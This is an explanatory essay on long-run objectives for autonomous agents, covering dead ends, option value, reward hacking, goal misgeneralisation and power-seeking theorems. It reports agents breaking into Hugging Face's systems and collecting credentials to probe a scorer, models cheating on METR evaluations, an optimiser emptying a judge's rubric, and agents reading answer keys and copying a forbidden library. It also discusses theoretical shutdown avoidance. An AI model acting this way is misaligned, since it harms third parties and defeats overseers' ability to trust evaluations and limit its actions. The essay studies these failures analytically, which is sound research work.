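# Long-run objectives for autonomous agents: the proposals and how they fail

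## What is a long-run objective, and what counts as a dead end?

A long-run objective is a standard for judging the whole future course of an autonomous agent, beyond any single task. An agent here is any system that observes, chooses actions and so affects what it observes next, such as a warehouse robot, a game-playing program, or a language model with tools and a memory. Most agents work towards a goal that somebody gave them for one job. That goal doesn't specify what the agent should do once the job ends, or what should happen if the goal turns out to be a mistake. An agent that runs for a long time may well face both situations.

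Researchers have proposed several standards to fill the gap. An agent might keep its options open, or make its possible futures as varied as it can. It might seek information and novelty, hold quantities such as battery charge near a target, or protect the options of the people around it. The proposals have to cope with some well-known failures: badly chosen fixed goals, pressure to gather power, attraction to noise, and behaviour that repeats without making progress. Many of the proposals also address the worry that the agent will end up in a situation from which it can reach little of value. The usual name for this is a "dead end", though the term covers quite different situations.

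### States, rewards and value

Sutton and Barto's textbook on how agents learn from reward, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office (chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*). The robot's *state* is everything about its situation that matters for the future, which here is only whether its battery is high or low. Its *actions* are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when its battery is low, go and recharge. After each action, the robot gets a single number as its *reward*. It gets 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving between states together make up a *Markov decision process*.

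Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The robot's total score is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. The *value* of a state under a policy is the average total score from that state onwards.

Some invented numbers show how much hangs on γ. Suppose a search on a high battery yields 2 cans on average and half the time drains the battery to low, while waiting yields 1 can and drains nothing. A robot with a low battery could wait there for ever, which is worth 1/(1 − γ). Or it could recharge for one step and then search whenever the battery is high, in which case

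V(high) = 2 + γ[½V(high) + ½V(low)], and V(low) = γV(high).

With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 10 and recharging about 12.4, so the robot should go and recharge. With γ = 0.5, waiting is worth 2 and recharging only 1.6, so it should stay where it is. Any long-run objective therefore includes a discount factor close to 1, which sets how far ahead to count but doesn't determine what to count.

Several of the proposed measures also use two quantities from information theory. *Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin 0. *Mutual information* measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a friend looks at the fair coin and truthfully reports how it landed, the report carries 1 bit about the coin. A report made at random, without regard to the coin, would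 be just as unpredictable but carry 0 bits about it. Empowerment, a measure of retained options, is based on the mutual information between an agent's actions and its later observations.

### Four kinds of dead end

An *absorbing state* is one that the agent can never leave. The can-collecting robot with a flat battery would be in one if nobody came to rescue it. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) describe such states as ones in which the agent's sensors, policy and actuators no longer function, so every action has the same result. They contrast this with ordinary training, where reaching a terminal state merely resets the simulation. They also treat irreversibility as proportional to the time and energy needed to undo a change, so breaking a glass jar is less reversible than taking off its lid. Absorbing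 states are not always harmful, since the goal in many planning problems is itself an absorbing state.

A dead end can also leave the agent free to move. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) studies regions where the agent keeps acting but none of its actions can change how things end. In the paper's definition, a terminal state is "undesired" if it prevents the agent from achieving the maximum return. A state is a dead end if every trajectory from it reaches an undesired terminal state with probability 1, in some finite and possibly random number of steps. Fatemi and colleagues point out that the dead end may lie long before the terminal state. They assume a signal on entry to an undesired terminal state but make no such assumption for dead ends.

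Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, gave a way to identify dead ends. The agent receives a reward of −1 whenever it enters a bad terminal state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The best value it can achieve from a state is then minus the smallest achievable probability of a bad outcome, which is exactly −1 if and only if the state is a dead end. In their toy world, Life-Gate, an agent can move through dead-end squares for a random number of steps before it reaches a "death gate", even though none of its actions can now take it to a "life gate". The counterpart of a dead end is a *rescue state*, from which some course of action is certain to lead to a good outcome. An agent in a rescue state can still fail by choosing the wrong actions, whereas every course of action from a dead end leads to a bad outcome.

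The medical paper then applied the method to the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. Fatemi and colleagues report that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. Neural networks estimated those chances from past records, and nobody could try the alternative treatments, so the percentage depends on how accurate the estimates are.

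Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a dead end more broadly, as any state from which the best policy has zero probability of reaching the goal. The agent's run doesn't have to end badly, or end at all. If an agent wanders forever in a sealed garden and its goal is outside, it is in a dead end by this definition but not by the 2019 one. The broader definition seems more useful for agents without a natural stopping point.

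Kolobov and colleagues distinguish dead ends that carry a finite penalty from those that carry an infinite one. Someone flying to a concert can treat missing it as a finite loss, the price of the ticket, and choose a cheap flight with a risky connection. A team climbing Everest may treat death as infinitely costly. Since every plan carries some risk of death, every plan then has infinite expected cost, and the team can't use expected cost to choose between them. Kolobov and colleagues propose maximising the probability of success first and comparing costs only among the plans that tie. A finite penalty D can also mislead the agent, by making a state with some chance of success score worse than a dead end. Suppose a state's only action costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. The state's expected cost is D + ε, which is higher than the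 dead end's cost of D, however large D is. They fix this by letting the agent give up at a cost of D in any state where the expected cost of continuing is D or more.

In a *loop*, a way out exists but the agent does not take it. A robot that keeps turning left, then right, in front of an open door is stuck only because of its policy. In the notation of Kolobov and colleagues, the best achievable probability of reaching the goal from that state is above zero, but the probability under the agent's actual policy is zero. Searching the map for inescapable states would miss this failure. A penalty on every step can help, since the total then grows without limit in an endless loop, but only if the agent registers the penalty and can change its policy in response. Language-model agents also get into loops, but the causes are harder to see.

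The last kind is *permanent commitment to a wrong goal*. The agent may be able to reach everything worth reaching and may never repeat itself, but it never pursues what its designers wanted. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them even at the cost of losing the game. The damage is limited if someone notices and changes the reward, but if nobody can change it, the designers are in much the same position as the agent in Life-Gate, with plenty of activity still to come and no good outcome possible. A test that relies on the agent's own reward will not detect the problem, because by that measure nothing has gone wrong.

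### What an open option is worth

Fixing a goal for good is an irreversible choice under uncertainty, and economists have studied such choices since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, asked when it makes sense to hold off from destroying something that nobody can replace. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the model in its barest form. The owner of a tract of land can preserve or develop it in each of two periods. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period the owner learns what each use is really worth. The *option value* of preserving in the first period is

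E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop]),

where E means the average over what the owner might learn. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning, and the second is the result of choosing now on the averages. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns something can always ignore it. It also does not depend on any dislike of risk. (Economists often say "quasi-option value", to keep it apart from an older quantity that does.)

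Suppose an agent faces two irreversible choices. One will prove worth 10 and the other 0, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Committing now yields 5 on average. Waiting until the answer is known yields 10, minus whatever is lost through the delay. The option to wait is therefore worth 5 before subtracting that loss, and waiting is better whenever the loss is less than 5. If the only loss comes from a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the agent should be willing to wait up to six steps for the answer, but not seven.

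Now suppose the agent learns nothing by waiting. It still has to guess, so it gets 5 on average, minus the loss from the delay, and the option is worth nothing. Partial learning falls in between. A hint that is right four times in five raises the average to 8, so the option is worth 3. Fisher makes the same point about the general model, where postponing a decision and learning in the meantime are valuable only together.

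This limits "keep your options open" as advice. The original argument also relies on the assumption that information arrives over time whatever one does, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". An agent that can learn only by trying things gains nothing from waiting. Waiting also doesn't always keep things as they are. The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* uses the example of climate policy, where delay avoids spending money that can't be recovered but lets warming continue, and some of that warming is irreversible too.

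Evidence on how large option values are in practice is thin and rather mixed. According to the OECD chapter, a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that ordinary valuation questions mattered much more. By contrast, Corrigan and colleagues used a survey about water quality at an Iowa lake to put the cost of committing early at more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. That survey had only 158 respondents.

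In all of this the uncertainty is about the world. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered uncertainty about the chooser's own future tastes. In his setup, people choose between sets of options and later pick one item from the set, as when they choose a restaurant and then order from its menu. Suppose that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one contained in it, and that a menu with both fish and meat can be strictly better than either alone. Someone who knew their future taste for certain would gain nothing from the second dish. Kreps proved that one can represent such choices as if the person were uncertain about their future tastes. The theorem describes a pattern of choice and does not establish what the person is actually thinking. Still, his version is closer to the position of an agent whose goal may turn out to be wrong, since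 that agent does not know what will be worth wanting. The formal measure called POWER is similar in that it averages the value an agent could reach over many possible goals.

### The four-door example

The proposed measures are easier to compare in a made-up environment small enough to work out by hand. An agent starts in a hall with four doors, and its first action must be to go through one of them. Each door leads into the first state of a room, and the agent then stays in that room for good. It can always observe which state it is in.

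| Room | States | Actions | Effect of an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closet | 1 | 1 | The agent stays where it is |
| Corridor | 2 | 2 | Each action leads to a chosen one of the 2 states |
| Workshop | 4 | 4 | Each action leads to a chosen one of the 4 states |
| Noise room | 4 | 4 | The next state is random, each equally likely, whatever the action |

The workshop and the noise room have the same number of states and actions, and an observer who saw only the sequence of states might find it hard to tell them apart. The agent chooses that sequence in the workshop but has no influence over it in the noise room. The example contains no rewards, so no room is better than another yet. The closet is an absorbing state, but if its single state were the only valuable one, entering the closet would be the right choice. Since no room has a way back to the hall, an agent that enters the workshop also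 gives up the other three rooms.

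## What goes wrong when an agent pursues one fixed objective?

Suppose a designer attaches a reward to one of the rooms in the four-door example. The agent now has a reason to choose one door over the others, which works well if the reward matches what the designer wants. But several things can go wrong. The reward may be a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. It may match at first and stop matching when circumstances change. It may have no level at which the agent has done enough. The agent may also do something irreversible before anybody notices the mistake. These faults often occur together, but each has its own mechanism, and fixing one may not fix the others.

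### Rewarding a stand-in

Designers use proxies because they can rarely measure what they want. For example, companies can't directly measure how helpful an answer is, so they train language models on people's ratings of answers, or on the output of another model that predicts those ratings. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines the *proxy gap* as the true value of an output minus its proxy reward. *Reward hacking* occurs when training shifts a model towards outputs with a high proxy reward and a lower true value.

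The gap may do little harm early in training, when a better score usually does mean a better answer. Later, strong optimisation moves the model towards outputs unlike those the rating model learned from, where the rating model's predictions are unreliable. Wang and colleagues add that any simple score gives the same mark to very different behaviours. A checker that looks only at the final answer can't distinguish a valid proof from a fabricated argument, and if fabrication takes less work, training will tend to favour it. They offer this as a hypothesis that connects many known cases.

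*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model, the judge, rated code from 1 to 5, while another, the optimiser, kept rewriting the judge's instructions. The system adopted whichever version brought the ratings closest to a set of reference ratings. At one point the optimiser replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the software filled in a default of 3 for each missing rating. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty rubric.

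In another of Wahi's cases, agents read stored answer keys and passed 100% of their tests when their true ability was 68%. The paper is one engineer's field report, its test suites have 9 to 100 cases, and a model produced most of the reference ratings for code. I wouldn't apply those percentages to other systems, but the empty rubric example doesn't depend on them.

### How selection picks out error

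A little arithmetic shows how much of a high score is real. Suppose that an option's score is its true value plus an error. The two are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and the same spread. An agent looks through many options and picks one that scores 4. True value and error have identical distributions, so on average each accounts for half of the score, and the expected true value is 2. More generally,

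E[true value | score] = score × (variance of true value) / (variance of true value + variance of error),

where the variance is the square of the spread. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, an option that scores 4 is worth only 1 on average.

The agent should still take the highest score it can find, since an option that scores 6 is worth 3 on average and so beats one that scores 4. Independent normal errors make results look better than they are, but they don't make further searching harmful.

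*Heavy-tailed* errors, whose extreme values are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution, are different. As a rough illustration, suppose the true value has a spread of 1, while the error has a spread of 1 for 99 options in 100 and 10 for the remaining one.

| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, occasional large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.87 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.34 |
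| 8 | 4 | 0.08 |

With ordinary errors, a score of 6 requires both an exceptionally good option and an exceptionally lucky error. When the error has a heavier tail, a single large error can produce the same score and is a much likelier explanation. An agent that compares ten options will seldom encounter such an error, but one that searches millions will encounter many and rank the affected options at the top, so searching harder makes the result worse. If the tail is heavier still, the expected true value of the top-scoring options falls back towards zero, the same as for an option picked at random.

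This result depends on how common extreme errors are relative to extreme successes. If they were equally common, the expected true value would again be half the score. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent of the agent's actions, but an agent that can tamper with its own scorer can create errors as large as it likes.

### Over-optimisation, then and now

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter rating model as a stand-in for the true objective and called its output the "gold" score. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its ratings. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by sampling many answers and keeping the one with the best proxy score.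 The gold score typically rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes experiments in which a proxy model picked the best of many sampled answers and a separate "gold" model, standing in for the true objective, scored the chosen answer. The gold score roughly followed the formula d(α − βd), where α and β are constants for each proxy model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, here those of the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. With larger proxy models, the score held up to larger values of d. Independent normal errors in the proxies could not produce such a fall, so their errors must have been of a more damaging kind. Because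 the gold score also came from a model, the curves reveal only a limited amount about human judgement.

Developers have since relied more on automatic checks, such as tests that run a program and compare its output with the right answer. These checks seem harder to fool than a model of human taste, but they are also proxies, and agents that can run code have more ways to get around them.

By June 2026 this had become a problem for people who measure what models can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallowed as cheating. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model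 it had evaluated with the same software.

METR's estimate of the model's time horizon varies by a factor of more than 20 depending on how it scores cheating attempts. If METR counts them as failures, as in its standard method, the estimate is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. It also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

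### Changed circumstances and wrongly learned goals

A reward can also be right at first and go wrong later because the agent's surroundings change. The can-collecting robot gets a reward of 1 for each can, which works while people leave empty cans lying around the office. If everyone switches to reusable cups, and the only cans left are full ones on people's desks, the same robot with the same reward will take their drinks.

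The agent may also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The learned goal and the intended one lead to the same behaviour during training, so the difference shows only in a new environment. Thorstad (2026) describes two examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys, but in places with many keys it collected keys and ignored the chests. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to harvest trees where trees were plentiful. It learned to chop as fast as possible, and in new environments it caused deforestation.

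Leike and colleagues rewarded an agent for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. We can distinguish this fault from the key-collecting agent's by checking how each behaviour scores under the reward the designers actually used. The bucket scores very well, so the reward was wrong, whereas hoarding keys scores badly under a reward for opening chests, so that agent learned the wrong goal. Rewriting the reward would fix the tomato problem but not the key problem, because the reward for opening chests was already correct. The key-collecting agent needed training in places where keys were common and chests were scarce.

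Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the concepts closely related to reward hacking. The two can be hard to tell apart in a large language model, because nobody can yet read a model's goal directly from its parameters, and the model's training may have included both bad rewards and too narrow a range of situations.

### No level that counts as enough

If an agent's objective is to collect as many cans as possible, one more can is always an improvement, so the agent can always use more time and resources. The objective gives no weight to damage to anything else. Thorstad quotes an extreme example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives every living person tumours because this is the fastest way to run the trials.

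An objective with a clear end point can have the same fault. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it doesn't. When it is 99% sure of having passed, it can still raise its expected reward by 0.009 by making itself 99.9% sure. If the objective has no penalty for effort, the agent should spend days on that improvement, and if it has no penalty for harming others, the agent should accept some harm as well. A penalty of 0.01 for each hour of work would make it stop. Set points and bounded goals are attempts to build in such a stopping point.

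### Commitment before correction

A designer who notices any of these mistakes can correct the objective, but the correction helps only if the agent can still reach something better. Suppose the designer in the four-door example gives a reward of 1 per step in the corridor and 0.9 per step in the workshop. An agent that treats the reward as final will enter the corridor, however small the margin. If the designer later discovers that the corridor is worthless, the agent can't get to the workshop, even if it adopts the corrected reward immediately.

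Let q be the probability that the corridor turns out to be worthless. The corridor's expected value is then 1 − q per step, so the workshop is better whenever q exceeds 10%. An agent with a fixed objective leaves q out of its calculation. It assigns zero option value to waiting because it assumes it has nothing left to learn about its objective. Some proposals try to put q back by making the agent uncertain about its goal.

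### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, a large group of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In each task, an agent had to use a particular software weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text as proof of success. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

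The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a general way to produce the correct text for any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it as well. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that before the investigation she had assumed they wanted to steal the answers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* puts more emphasis on a search for solutions. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agrees that most of the agents already had the correct text. The scorer did not check how they got it, so this effort did not improve their scores.

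The incident involved most of the faults above. A passing score was a proxy for hacking skill, and OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting such proxies. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that drove the attack. This suggests that the reward was badly specified. But during the July tests, the agents were no longer being rewarded for anything they did to the scorer, so goal misgeneralisation may also be part of the explanation. The agents may have learned to pursue a passing grade in training and kept pursuing it when it no longer earned them a reward.

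The agents were also in a new situation, since OpenAI had not trained them to work on separate tasks while sharing an improvised message board. They had no good stopping point either. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI says that the agents rarely gave up, and that some continued the attack days after they had found the correct text. Those agents closely resemble the one that is 99% sure it has passed and keeps working to remove the last 1% of doubt.

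The details call for caution because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part, to read the transcripts. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they might not have noticed if the model had lied in its analysis. The training explanation comes from OpenAI's own review. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

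### Does understanding the instruction prevent this?

Many of the older examples involve simple agents with no understanding of what their designers meant. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), whose argument Thorstad takes up, reply that language models have a good understanding of morality and of what people mean, so they should be much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad also argues that a system with such broad training is unlikely to confuse collecting keys with opening chests, and that wrongly learned goals should become rarer as training covers more situations.

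He grants that some badly specified rewards and wrongly learned goals will go undetected, but he disputes that these faults will be severe enough to make agents permanently disempower humanity.

The reply does seem to rule out a machine that gives people tumours because it doesn't realise they would mind. But Thorstad asked a model what it *would* do, and the July incident is evidence of what agents did. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside the intended scope, then added, "Yet goal solution". Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was gathering pace quickly joined in.

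Training by reward strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, whether or not the model understood that the designers wanted something else. The agent that copied the software library had raised the possibility of a "grading integrity issue" in its reasoning before copying it.

Some of the evidence favours the reply. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that some agents refused to take part because they considered it unethical. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of its original level. Those agents used the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and the instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds. If that result holds up, clearly stated limits greatly reduce such break-ins, as one would expect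 of models that understand instructions and usually follow them. However, OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. And if agents respect a limit only when somebody has stated it, designers must still specify the objective correctly in advance, which the model's understanding was supposed to make easier.

Thorstad argues that no existing example of goal misgeneralisation is nearly as severe as the catastrophic argument needs. But Cotra thinks the July incident was more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent editing its tests or opening an answer file, to a full AI takeover. I find her estimate hard to assess, because it depends on how quickly several trends continue, and the agents made little attempt to hide from people. The evidence also doesn't show that they set out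 to control anyone. Trying to pass a test was enough to lead them to attack another company. By then some of them had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group.

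## Why would agents with different goals seek the same things?

Some agents in the Hugging Face attack gathered credentials and access that can help an agent pass a test but would help just as much with stealing money or curing a disease. More generally, the *instrumental convergence thesis* is that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, because some means are useful for almost any goal.

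### Three claims in one thesis

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed a version of the thesis in 2008. Clark (2026) summarises Omohundro's list of "drives" in *The Veto Variable*: goal-driven systems will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources. Omohundro called these "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One of his examples is a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off.

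The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard argument in 2012. He wrote that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that most of these are forms of power. An agent that no longer exists can't pursue anything, and resources and information let an existing agent pursue more.

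Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that certain things would help agents achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue those things. The strongest is that agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, and the usual argument for catastrophe depends on this claim. Very few people who want money also want to rule the world. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

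### From possible futures to POWER

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove part of the thesis mathematically. They start with a Markov decision process without rewards, like the four-door example, and ask which actions would be best under many different rewards.

They describe each possible future by its *visit distribution*, which records how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose an agent starts in the first state of the corridor and γ is 0.5. If it stays there forever, it makes 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 discounted visits to that state. If it moves to the second state and stays, it makes 1 discounted visit to each. If it goes back and forth, it makes 4/3 discounted visits to the first state and 2/3 to the second.

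A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of its visits to each state times that state's reward. The visits from going back and forth are a weighted average of the other two policies' visits, so its value can't be higher than both of theirs. The corridor therefore has two futures worth considering, compared with one for the closet.

The *POWER* of a state is the average value that an agent could reach from it over many possible reward functions:

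POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function, V\* is the value of state s under the best policy for R, and E means the average over the reward functions under consideration. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets the reward for its present state whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the remaining total into an average reward per step. Otherwise, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

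Suppose each state in the four-door example has an independent reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in the workshop should go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. If that reward is m, then V\* − R(s) is γm/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves m. The workshop's POWER is therefore the average of the highest of four random numbers. For n such numbers, this average is n/(n + 1), because n random points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 pieces of equal average length. In the noise room, the agent can't choose a state, so it gets the average reward instead of the highest.

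| Room | POWER | How often this is the best door |
|---|---|---|
| Closet | 1/2 | 13.9% |
| Corridor | 2/3 | 27.8% |
| Workshop | 4/5 | 55.6% |
| Noise room | 1/2 | 2.7% |

The POWER values are for the first state of each room and are the same for every discount factor. The last column is for an agent in the hall that cares only about its long-run average reward. Each of the seven states in the closet, corridor and workshop is equally likely to have the highest reward of the seven. The noise room is the best choice only when the average of its four rewards is higher than that reward, which rarely happens.

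The closet and the noise room have the same POWER, but the closet is the best door about five times as often. This is possible because POWER measures how much reward an agent could get on average, which is different from how often a choice is best. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the second action is best for two thirds of random reward functions. An agent that always chose the state with more POWER would therefore sometimes make an extra effort to reach options it usually had no use for.

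### What "most reward functions" means

The abstract of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* reports that "most reward functions" make it optimal to keep options available. "Most" here refers to the different ways of assigning the same rewards to states. Suppose the closet state and the two corridor states have rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in some order. A corridor state gets the 0.9 in four of the six possible orders, so a patient agent should choose the corridor in those four.

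The proof starts with any arrangement of rewards that makes the closet better than the corridor, and swaps the closet's reward with that of one particular corridor state. The corridor now contains the highest reward, so it is better. Each arrangement that favours the closet has its own partner that favours the corridor, so arrangements that favour the closet can never be the majority.

The same argument applies whenever one set of possible futures contains a relabelled copy of another. Turner and colleagues prove that the state with the larger set then has at least as much POWER for most permutations of any starting rewards. Under some further conditions on which states each action can reach, entering the larger region is also optimal for most permutations. "Most" means that, among the permutations that favour one side or the other, at least half favour the larger set. The result therefore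 doesn't show that most of the reward functions a designer would be likely to write favour the larger set. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward and that some permutations are likelier than others in practice.

The result applies to shutdown if we model it as a state the agent can't leave, like the closet. If an agent maximises its long-run average reward and can reach several other states where it could stay forever, most permutations of the rewards make shutdown the wrong choice. In Pac-Man, for example, moving into a ghost ends the game, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open. Most rewards would therefore favour staying alive, even rewards unrelated to the game's usual score.

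### The assumption that the policy is optimal

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can always observe its state and its reward depends only on the states it visits. Above all, it assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues use a lottery to illustrate the problem with this assumption. One policy picks the winning ticket, but nobody would say that the buyer has the power to win. Similarly, the workshop's POWER of 4/5 is calculated for an agent that knows where each action leads and which state has the highest reward. An agent that acted at random there would get 1/2 on average, the same as in the noise room.

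Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), relaxes this assumption by extending the POWER comparisons to nearly optimal policies. Two states keep their order if the difference in their POWER is larger than what the agent loses by falling short of the optimum. The workshop has about 0.13 more POWER than the corridor, so it stays ahead for any agent that loses less than that per step.

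In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to *retargetable* decision-makers. An agent is retargetable if changing a setting, such as its reward, can redirect it from one outcome to another, even if it doesn't find the best policy. If one choice leads to more outcomes than another, most permutations of the setting will lead such an agent to make that choice. Clark notes that the result still describes tendencies across many possible objectives, not the behavior of any particular agent.

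Krakovna and Kramár (2023) considered agents that have learned a goal in training. Many goals may fit the rewards an agent received, and they argue that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Considering only these goals makes their result more relevant to real systems, because it excludes goals that training would have corrected. But as Clark observes, their result comes from analysis, not an experiment, and it assumes that training gives the agent one of these goals.

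Turner and colleagues cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) cites a 2022 piece by Turner for the point that rewards change a system's parameters but don't become its goal by doing so. A trained system might instead follow a collection of habits that each apply in certain situations. A theorem about policies that are optimal for a reward would then reveal little about a system trained on that reward.

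Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a system made of habits can still respond to what is useful. Training selects habits because they work, and a sufficiently general system would probably learn to plan. This seems right, but it replaces a proof with a plausible prediction about training.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad first objects that the theorem supports the wrong premise. In the argument for catastrophe, avoiding shutdown explains why people couldn't easily stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with a discount factor near 1 will accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they don't prove it. And having more POWER only means being better placed to achieve one's goals, which an agent trying to save whales would also want.

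He next objects that the threat may be easy to remove. A designer could replace the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large set of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

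The effect shows up in the four-door example if we add a fifth door that leads to a sealed room of 100 harmless, freely connected states. The room's POWER is 100/101, or about 0.99, compared with 0.8 for the workshop. If the rewards are random, the sealed room is the best choice about 93% of the time.

Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with an awkward choice. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case designers could solve the problem by offering agents a Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting 40 sheep and 41. But then we can no longer predict what the agent would do from the number of states, and we can't infer much from shutdown being a single state.

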